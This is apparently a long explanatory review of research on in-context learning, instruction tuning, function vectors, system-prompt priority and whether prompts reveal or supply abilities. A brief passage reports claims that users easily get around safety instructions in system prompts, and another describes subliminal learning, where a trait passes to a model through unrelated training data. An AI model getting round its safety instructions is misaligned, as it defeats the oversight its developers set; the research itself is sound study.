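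With up to about 64 training functions, the network behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new functions. With more, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. There was a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Just below it, further training on the same functions moved the network towards memorising, and above it, closer to ridge regression. A smaller network's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 functions.

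Above the threshold, the network predicts its training functions less accurately than it would if it had memorised them. A Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only those functions would not lose this accuracy, so Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour non-Bayesian. Something in the training process must favour the more general solution. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. The figures can't be applied to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text.

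### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment for up to 50 million steps. The ability to learn from context rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. The network was switching to memorised labels, even though the context alone was enough to solve every training sequence. Deeper networks lost the ability too. More classes or a moderate skew delayed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. The ability also declined when word vectors from LLaMA replaced the drawings, but this was still a small network learning an artificial task.

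Two years later, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined the switch inside a two-layer, attention-only network. Suppose one character has the label 24 in training and another has 25, and a prompt swaps them. For the first character, the network would answer 25 early in training, following the prompt, but later it would answer 24, the label it had memorised. It could give the memorised answer only if 24 appeared as a label somewhere in the prompt, so even the later strategy depended partly on context.

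Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which copy a label from the prompt to the output. Only the first-layer heads change, at first passing information about each drawing to the label after it, as in an induction pair, and later attending to the label itself. The shared heads help explain why the network learns from context at all, even though it eventually stops doing so. When the labels changed in every sequence, so that memorising them was useless, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once it was given the second-layer weights of a network that had learned to use memorised labels.

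Learning from context persisted when the prompt included the exact drawing the model had to label. Using identical drawings removed the disadvantage this strategy had when the model needed to match different drawings of the same character.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading as a trade-off. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but it is more complex because the network has to store every task. Their formula is

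log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × loss saved − extra complexity

where N is the number of training steps, and γ and α are fitted constants. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, then adjusted it with a third constant. Suppose that the first term is 0.1√N and the extra complexity is 10. The network generalises until step 10,000, when the two terms are equal, and then increasingly memorises. If more tasks double the extra complexity to 20, the switch comes at step 40,000. More tasks can also shrink the loss saved, which delays it further.

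The three-constant formula closely predicted the outputs of small transformers throughout training on three artificial tasks: estimating what is in an urn, linear regression, and labelling. For regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. The researchers tested these predictions only on sequences from the training tasks. In the urn experiments, networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks, contrary to the claim by Raventós and colleagues. Some thresholds may therefore only mark where the drift becomes too slow to notice.

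### Two circuits in one small transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy identified the parts of a network that carry out each strategy. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and a table of the probability of each next state given the current one. The researchers drew the K tables at random before training and kept them fixed.

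After the sequence A B A C A B A, the network could predict the next state in several ways:

| Strategy | Information used | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | How often each state has occurred | A, with probability 4/7 |
| Pair statistics | What has followed A so far | B, with probability 2/3 |
| Memorising | Which training chain the sequence resembles | The entry for A in that chain's stored table |

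Predicting from frequencies or pair statistics also works on new chains, though pair statistics are more accurate. Memorising the training chains allows good predictions from a shorter sequence, but fails on new chains.

The network computes pair statistics with a statistical induction head, which works like an ordinary induction pair except that the second-layer head averages the states at all positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state. The circuit forms suddenly. Recording the previous state and matching it with the current one are of little use separately, so the loss hardly changes while both are weak. Gibson and colleagues calculated that slight correlations in the data strengthen both until they start to work together, and then the loss drops sharply.

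For memorising, the network uses a different circuit, the task-recognition head:

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector φ, and the last MLP, ψ, combines φ with the current state to produce the prediction. The first MLP is essential because it makes λ nonlinear, so that each pair can have its own code and the model can distinguish sequences such as AABBAABB… and ABABABAB…. These sequences contain equal numbers of As and Bs, so their averages would be practically the same if λ merely added a vector for each state.

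To test this account, the researchers took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted from the first chain's table. Hendel and colleagues had done something similar with task vectors in language models, but here the researchers could also examine what the vector represents. Using linear probes, they found evidence that φ encodes how probable each training chain is, much like a Bayesian posterior.

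### A race and a limit on capacity

The number of training chains determines which circuit wins:

| Chains in training | Strategies over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Frequencies, then memorising |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Frequencies, then pair statistics, then memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | Frequencies, then pair statistics permanently |

The threshold of 94 chains depends on how quickly the network memorises the chains relative to how quickly it forms the induction head. The induction head takes the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer as their number grows. The circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and receives more of the training signal, which holds the other back. With 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed the induction head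 early or did not form it at all. Slowing the induction head's development roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing, raised the threshold tenfold.

The threshold of 7,000 chains seems to depend on the network's capacity. As the number of chains approached 7,000, memorising took over later, and the researchers infer that above the threshold it would never take over. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation. A second estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000. In a simplified model, the limit depended mainly on the length of φ and the depth of the MLP that takes it as input. Removing one hidden layer from that MLP cut the limit to about a tenth.

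These two thresholds help reconcile the earlier results. A network can generalise at first and then lose the ability, because memorising is slower, or it can generalise permanently because it has no room to store all the tasks. The threshold values apply only to this task and network size.

### Learning from context without standard attention

The simplified model had no attention heads. It received neighbouring pairs directly and took a plain average of their vectors, so it could not give more weight to relevant positions. It still predicted new chains nearly as well as possible when training was varied enough and φ had at least about 100 numbers, enough for all 10 × 10 transition probabilities. So an induction head is not the only circuit that can learn from context.

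Recurrent networks learned from examples in the prompt in one study but not in another. Chan and colleagues tried two older kinds, including LSTMs, with the same number of weights as their transformer, and neither did better than guessing on new characters. But LSTMs did learn from examples when Xie and colleagues trained them on artificial text.

Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, offer a reason why such networks might memorise instead. They studied state space models, recurrent networks with a gate that controls how quickly older content fades. In their task, P items have fixed labels, but each prompt flips a label with probability ε, and the model has to report the label shown in the prompt. Let α be the fraction of an example's signal that remains when the model reaches the question. At the start of training, learning from the prompt outpaces memorising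 if α is above roughly

√((1 − 2ε) / P)

With 100 items and 18% of the labels flipped, this is √(0.64/100) = 0.08. A model that starts well below this value memorises first. It eventually learns to use the prompt, but the delay grows roughly as 1/(α ln(1/α)), and α shrinks exponentially with distance. A weaker gate avoids the delay but lets irrelevant material build up in long prompts.

The researchers also tested this on Mamba language models that they fine-tuned to call software tools described in the prompt. Changing the pretrained gate before fine-tuning could raise or lower the rate of hallucinations, and weakening it could improve performance.

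### Evidence from language models during training

The evidence for the thresholds and the fading comes from small networks, and it is uncertain how far either applies to language models. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the more tasks the training data contains, the longer a model trains before it shifts to memorising. If so, a model trained on ordinary text, which contains many tasks, might keep the ability to learn from a prompt throughout any realistic length of training.

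Researchers have seen language models start copying from context suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form over a short part of training, and *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that copying from context at first lags behind the improvement in loss, then rises abruptly to its maximum. Regularisation, which includes penalties on large weights, made copying develop faster or more strongly.

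Other parts of the ability develop more gradually. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on prompts where copying a nearby demonstration gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third tended to give the copied answer, and most of the rest tended to give the other. Versions saved earlier in training prioritised the relevant parts of the prompt long before their accuracy rose above chance. Training models on synthetic documents that define word endings and later include questions about them shifted the models from copying towards combining information.

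## Why does a plain instruction work without examples?

A base model continues an instruction the way a document containing it might go on, which isn't always what the user wants. OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) shows GPT-3 responding to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said the model was guessing how a pattern would continue "if this was text on a random webpage".

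A plain instruction can work without examples when the most probable continuation is an answer. Suppose that 70% of the documents that contain a request are lists of similar requests, and that a reply follows in the other 30%. After the request alone, another request is more likely than a reply. If the user adds "Answer:", and this is 20 times as common in documents with replies, the odds of a reply rise from 3:7 to 60:7, a probability of about 90%. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, report that base models given only a question may repeat it, invent more questions, add background or answer unhelpfully. A simple template that marked where the question ended and the answer began was enough to get consistent replies.

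### Training on instructions

Instruction tuning makes a reply the default by fine-tuning a base model on instructions paired with suitable responses. The loss is the next-token loss from pretraining, usually counted only on the response:

loss = −ln p(response | instruction)

Tuning a model on requests to translate makes it better at following them. More surprisingly, tuning also helps with kinds of task that the researchers left out of the tuning data.

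In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tested this on a base model with 137 billion weights. They rewrote 62 data sets as instructions, with ten wordings for each, and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. For example, to test whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they tuned a version without any data sets of that type or on paraphrasing, a similar task. They repeated this for other clusters. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets when neither was given demonstrations, though FLAN used the wording that had worked best on a separate set of questions.

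When the researchers tuned the model on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, it did much worse on the held-out tasks, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself. Tuning also did little for tasks that were already written as unfinished sentences, where FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven. This would make sense if tuning mainly teaches a model to recognise a request, because an unfinished sentence already shows what should come next.

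In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, tuning lowered accuracy on held-out tasks. The researchers suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. That limit depends on the method, though, because Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, succeeded with a model of 11 billion weights. They trained this model, T0, which had a different architecture, on prompts from 36 contributors, whom they had encouraged to vary the style. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times as large, on nine of 11 data sets from four held-out types of task.

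OpenAI used requests from its customers instead of academic data sets. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict which output they would prefer.
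3. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of outputs that the second model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also preferred the largest InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons with a GPT-3 whose prompt contained examples of following instructions. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though it often replied in English. Both kinds of task were very rare in the fine-tuning data, but Ouyang and colleagues gave examples of these abilities without measuring them. The FLAN and T0 experiments are therefore better evidence that instruction-following carries over to new tasks.

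"Held out" in these experiments means absent from the fine-tuning data. Sanh and colleagues point out that common tasks may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

### New skills or easier access

OpenAI says this training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and notes that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That ratio is only weak evidence for the claim, because a little training can still teach a model something new.

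Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) put the idea more strongly in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback for 65%. The researchers also read 20 answers to kinds of request missing from the 1,000 examples, and judged 45% excellent and 20% failures.

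To find what tuning changes, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in it. Llama 2 7B and its chat version had the same top choice at 77.7% of positions. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of the chosen tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words such as "However" and "Thank", while the facts in the answers mostly came at positions where the models agreed.

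But this comparison gives the base model a lot of help. At every position, it continues from text the tuned model has already written, so its own mistakes never carry forward. If 5% to 7% of tokens differ, the base model would probably have written something else at 10 to 14 places in a 200-token answer. Most of these differences come early, when a single token can determine the direction of the rest of the answer. Some affect more than style, such as "sorry" and "cannot", which can determine whether the model answers at all.

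Lin and colleagues also got base models to act as assistants without tuning, using a system prompt and three examples written in an assistant's style. On their own tests, this method matched or beat the official tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. The base models evidently already had much of the ability they needed, although they still required examples.

### Tuning without instructions

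Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions from the training data altogether. They fine-tuned models on the responses from the LIMA data with nothing in place of the requests, so the training could not teach which response belongs to which request. They also tried tuning on a single narrow task. A language model then judged the results against those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, where 50% would mean equal quality:

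| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B (% of comparisons won) | OLMo 7B (% won) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems from their titles | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes from their titles | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Python code from descriptions | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model tuned only on poems could therefore write a recipe or a biography when asked. It wrote verse mainly in response to requests like those in its tuning data.

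Hewitt and colleagues explain the first of these results by how base models rank responses. They compared the probability a model assigned to the right response to an instruction with the probability it assigned to a good response to a different instruction. The base Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right response 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version 77.4%, so tuning had not improved this ranking.

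A model can rank answers correctly and still almost never produce one. Suppose a base model receives a request for a tiramisu recipe. It assigns a log-probability of −60 nats to the recipe, −90 to an answer to some other request, and −12 to a second request, so it will almost always write the second request. If tuning adds 50 nats to anything that looks like an answer, the recipe rises to −10 and becomes the most probable of the three, even though the tuning contained no information about tiramisu.

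The change can be as simple as three handwritten rules, whose probabilities the researchers multiplied by those of the base model. The rules slowly raised the probability of ending the answer, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after tuning on poems. That win rate is still low, so the rules explain why the model follows instructions at a basic level but don't account for good answers.

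An earlier study, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023), also raised doubts about what the instructions contribute. Its prompts consisted of a task description, a worked example and a new case. Removing either the description or the example reduced performance less than expected.

All comparisons with base models depend on what was in the pretraining text. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, and web text collected since late 2022 also contains chatbot conversations. A recent base model that follows a bare instruction may therefore have seen many examples of this in pretraining. Llama 2's developers did not rule out having included instruction data. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and OLMo gave similar results, so undisclosed instruction tuning is unlikely to explain the whole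 effect.

### Criticism of the hypothesis

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such experiments show how far superficial methods can go, but not that alignment as a whole is superficial. Other critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning than the hypothesis seems to allow.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that part of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose to measure instead

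complexity of a task = length of the shortest program that reaches a given score

where the program can use the model's weights at no cost. Any prompt, training data or weight change that it adds counts towards its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find for mathematics, translation and instruction-following.

Some programs of only 151 kilobytes adapted a model well enough for strong performance. But models that had only been through pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. Both sides are therefore partly right. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, and a little information can unlock much of it, but the remaining improvement can take far more. A plain instruction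 of 50 letters is a program of about 50 bytes. On this view, it works because post-training has already stored most of the longer program in the weights.

### How the network represents an instruction

A function vector is the sum of a few heads' outputs, and it makes a model perform a task. If instructions and demonstrations specify the same task, they might produce the same function vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, using about 50 simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They had a large Llama model write instructions and used the five that worked best for each task. They then extracted the vectors much as Todd and colleagues had done with demonstrations. They replaced the instruction with an uninformative text, such as a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another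 task, whereas Todd and colleagues had shuffled the answers among examples. They built each vector from the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks.

On prompts with no instruction or demonstrations, adding this vector to the residual stream a third of the way up the network raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This failed in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because the vector was added at the wrong depth for that model.

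The vectors for instructions came largely from different heads than those for examples. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. By chance, two sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The effect of instructions was also spread more thinly across the heads. Instructions and examples therefore seem to work through partly different mechanisms, which could explain why prompts often work better with both.

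Adding both vectors at once usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. The gain alone therefore does not establish that the two vectors carry different information.

They also took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly to the post-trained level, while the Llama 3.2 models gained little or did slightly worse. Where it worked, the base model could already do the task when given the right vector, so it had lacked a reliable way to produce that vector from the instruction. In the OLMo 2 family, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on preferences, but the final stage,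 reinforcement learning, made little difference.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked at an earlier point in the prompt, the punctuation mark that ends the instruction, where the vector can't yet depend on the question. When they inserted vectors from this position into a prompt with a filler token in place of the instruction, the right answer became more likely. Vectors from two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so testing one layer at a time can underestimate their influence.

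The base models had such vectors too, and from them a simple classifier could identify the task an instruction described with more than 98% accuracy. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that post-training lets these vectors select the right circuit in later layers. This would fit the transfer of vectors to base models, but the researchers traced the circuits only in models with a billion weights and followed only the strongest attention links.

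### How system prompts gained their weight

A system prompt has priority over the user's message only if training gives it that priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts to do this. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models to put system instructions first, and Wu and colleagues marked each token's priority in the model's input vectors. Another group found that models trained to prioritize system instructions often learn superficial shortcuts instead of learning to separate the roles.

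To measure the result, Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON, a data format, or in plain prose. They put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then compared this with putting both in the user's message. The table shows how much more often a model followed an instruction because it was in the system prompt:

| Model | Effect of the system prompt (percentage points) |
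|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

All the models followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict, so the differences come from how they handle conflicts. The effect is probably close to zero for Gemma 3 because it has no separate system role.

When the system prompt conflicted with another instruction, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt only 10% of the time. Before the model had written anything, a probe reading its vectors could predict with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow, compared with 80% when predicting from the type and wording of the instructions alone. On four of the conflicts, adding a suitable vector in layer 12 raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The vector that best separated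 the two outcomes had almost no such effect, which shows that information a probe can read does not necessarily determine the answer.

Some kinds of system prompt also change the computation more than others. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, gave 17 models 100 questions with and without various system prompts, and counted the layers in which the vectors changed noticeably. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a character changed 50% of layers on average, prompts about format 45%, and safety instructions only 7%. A probe could still identify the kind of prompt at every layer.

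Usama and Chang argue that this explains why users can easily get around safety instructions. But they asked general questions about facts, reasoning and writing, which a good safety instruction should not change the answers to, while a request to speak like a Shakespearean actor affects every answer. To test their explanation, researchers would need to measure the same changes on requests that the safety instruction tells the model to refuse.

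## Does a good prompt reveal an ability or supply it?

Suppose a model scores 5% on a translation test with one prompt and 80% with another. The same gain could come from an ability the model already had or from information in the prompt. If the better prompt only adds "Translate into English:", the model had already learned the language and the prompt got it to use what it had learned. If the language is an invented one and the better prompt contains a dictionary and a grammar, the prompt supplied knowledge that the model could not have had.

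Low scores are ambiguous too. A model may score 5% because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but treats the prompt as a different task, as GPT-3 did when it continued a request with more requests. Many prompts both reveal an ability and supply part of it. For example, a dictionary in the prompt supplies vocabulary, but it helps only a model that can already look up words and build sentences from them.

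### Counting bits

Fine-tuning raises the same problem, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. A model that already has an ability should need little information from the training data before it performs well, while a model that lacks it should need a lot. Their measure is

excess description length = sum of the losses on the n training answers, each taken before the model trains on it − n × final loss on new answers

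If losses are measured in bits, the sum is the length of the message needed to send someone all the training answers, provided both sides start with the same model and train it as they go. The subtracted term is the number of bits the finished model would still need to send n new answers. The difference is the information helpful for new cases that training moved from the data into the weights.

Take 100 examples whose answers are codes, with 16 equally likely codes to choose from, so a model that knows nothing has a loss of 4 bits per answer. One model has the ability and only needs two examples to recognise the task. Another lacks it, and its loss falls by 0.04 bits with each example. A third gets random answers, from which there is nothing to learn:

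| Case | Training answers (bits) | 100 new answers afterwards (bits) | Excess description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Missing ability | 202 | 0 | 202 |
| Random answers | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The first two models have the same accuracy as each other before training and again after it, but the one without the latent ability absorbed 25 times as much information. After 10 examples, the model with the ability has absorbed 0.8 bits per example, and this falls to 0.08 after 100, while the figure for the model without it rises from 0.2 to 2. Donoway and colleagues expect that, in general, the amount per example falls steadily when training brings out an ability and may rise at first when training teaches one.

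They preview experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models that fit this. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The measure depends on the training method, though, and learning the answer format can look like learning the task unless the researcher scores only the answer. It also applies to fine-tuning, so a low value doesn't guarantee that any prompt will bring out the ability.

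### Two tokens that start a base model reasoning

Roughly the same accounting works for prompts, because a short prompt can't carry much information. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang and colleagues fixed the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let it write the rest. They took the 20 openings the model was most likely to produce and kept the one that led to the most agreement among its answers to the same problem. Picking one opening from 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and they chose it without using the correct answers.

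For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while a version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its reinforcement-learning counterpart, but made little difference on programming tasks. Since 4.3 bits can't contain a method for solving competition problems, the method must have been in the weights.

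Longer answers don't explain the gain, because some other openings produced replies twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored lower than no fixed opening.

The explanation is in the training text. During mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected material, Olmo was trained on data that included synthetic worked reasoning, and 83% of those texts begin with "Okay". To test whether this association was the cause, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. The model trained on the unedited data had responded to the opening "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edited data, accuracy after that opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

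"Okay" still worked after this edit, perhaps because the model had learned the association before mid-training. It stopped working when the researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer texts. The model then wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

They did the same with an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. "Think duck duck goose" then raised accuracy to 17%, compared with 15% for "Think step by step". So an instruction to reason may work partly because the model has learned to associate its wording with a kind of text, whatever the words mean.

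Here, a prompt can "reveal" an ability even if the model was trained on it. Olmo had been trained on many worked solutions before anyone fixed its opening tokens. None of the openings the researchers tried worked for Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because its training data contained less of this material.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly taught the models to start their replies differently. It raised the probability of the effective opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two positions, the base and trained models gave similar probabilities to the next token, given the same preceding text. This comparison, like the one by Lin and colleagues, gives the base model help at every position. But when the base version of Olmo was given only an opening written by the trained model and continued on its own,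 it matched the trained model's accuracy.

This bears on a dispute that Yue, Chen and colleagues opened in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

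pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts, often a few hundred. To see how this can happen, suppose that on each attempt a trained model has a 90% chance of solving any problem in 60% of the set and no chance on the rest, while its base model has a 1% chance on every problem. The trained model would score about 54% with one attempt per problem and 60% with 256, while the base model would go from 1% to 92%. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

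Some later results also support this view. Wang and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues in which even randomly assigned rewards improved some models' reasoning, which suggests that the training strengthened habits the models already had from pretraining.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing with 256 attempts per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the trained models kept their advantage over the base models. In a second reply, *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and found some tasks that the base model failed however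 many attempts it had.

Both sides could be right about the runs they studied, because whether a base model "has" a solution is a matter of degree. A solution with a probability of 1 in 256 is 8 bits away, and a few hundred attempts will probably find it. One that is 100 bits away is absent in practice, so if training makes it likely, the model has learned something. The experiments with "Okay" and "Alright" cover only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, so they don't show what the longer, multi-stage training of commercial models adds.

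### Rules that exist only in the prompt

To show clearly that a prompt supplies an ability, we need a task that the model can't do without the information in the prompt. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to provide such tasks. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents, called contexts. Experts invented the contents, altered real material or used obscure and very recent sources. The contexts include the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language, product manuals and experimental data from which the model has to work out a law. An expert took about 20 hours on average to prepare one context and its tasks.

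When researchers withheld the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks, so nearly all success with the contexts depends on information that the prompt supplied. With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of the ten models in the first results, from February 2026. The average was 17.2%.

These figures understate how much the models learned. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and a model gets credit only if its answer meets all of them. A model that met each criterion with 92% probability, independently of the others, would solve only about 25% of the tasks. In one example, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery and demands a function that the drone's manual doesn't contain. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative procedure left out a required airspace request and the delivery details. It met two of the four criteria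 and got no credit.

Results also varied with what the models had to do with the new material. All ten models solved at least 29% of the tasks on applying invented laws and regulations, where the relevant provision is stated explicitly. Most solved less than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematics. On average, they solved 11.8% of the tasks that required discovering a pattern in data or working inside a simulated environment.

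Dou and colleagues point out that the knowledge in these tasks is new, while the reasoning that uses it comes from the model. A better prompt can therefore still reveal an ability, even when the document supplies every fact. In April 2026, *From Context to Skills* reported a score of 21.1% for GPT-5.1 in its own run, and 25.8% when the prompt also contained written "skills" generated from the same context. Those skills made the document easier to use. The models in both tests date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

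### Abilities that prompts did not bring out

Training can also produce abilities that researchers have failed to reproduce with prompts. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words and to answer with just the number. It was right 27.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on 39,600 such questions raised its accuracy to 95.2%.

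The researchers then had the fine-tuned model answer 11,000 unrelated requests, removed anything about counting or spelling, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. This copy counted letters correctly 59.8% of the time. This effect is called subliminal learning, and so far it has appeared mainly between models that share the same starting weights. None of the system prompts the researchers tried matched the copy's score, and the best vector they found to add to the residual stream reached 48.8%.

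The copy had seen no counting exercises, so its training probably strengthened a weak ability the original model already had. If so, the prompts failed to bring out a latent ability. But the questions asked for only a number, which kept the model from writing out the words letter by letter, and written steps generally help with this kind of task. The result therefore shows a limit only of prompts that demand an immediate answer.

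The other task used a function that no training text could have contained. A small neural network with random weights turned four whole numbers into four others, and the model had to predict the output. Before training, only 0.1% of the model's replies had the right format. After training on 50,000 examples, its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the outputs. Again, no system prompt matched even the weaker copy trained on unrelated text, whose predictions accounted for 38%.

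Here the ability was missing, so no wording of the prompt could reveal it. But the small network has only 420 weights, so a prompt might still supply the ability by listing them all and letting the model work through the arithmetic in writing.

### What a prompt can change in theory

Two theoretical results seem to disagree about how far this can go. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied what happens to an attention head when someone puts a prefix before a text. Because the softmax weights sum to one, the new output is

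(1 − s) × old output + s × average value of the prefix tokens

where s is the share of attention that the prefix takes and the average is weighted by attention. Take the head that read "drank a cup", with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the output (2.84, 1.16). Add a prefix token with a score of 2 and the value (0, 5). It takes 40% of the attention, and the output becomes

0.6 × (2.84, 1.16) + 0.4 × (0, 5) = (1.70, 2.70)

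The three old weights shrink to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, but "drank" still gets 2.7 times as much attention as "a". The prefix can pull the output towards its own values, but it can't make this head give "a" more attention than "drank". Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts are good at bringing out skills a model already has, but may fail on new tasks that need new patterns of attention.

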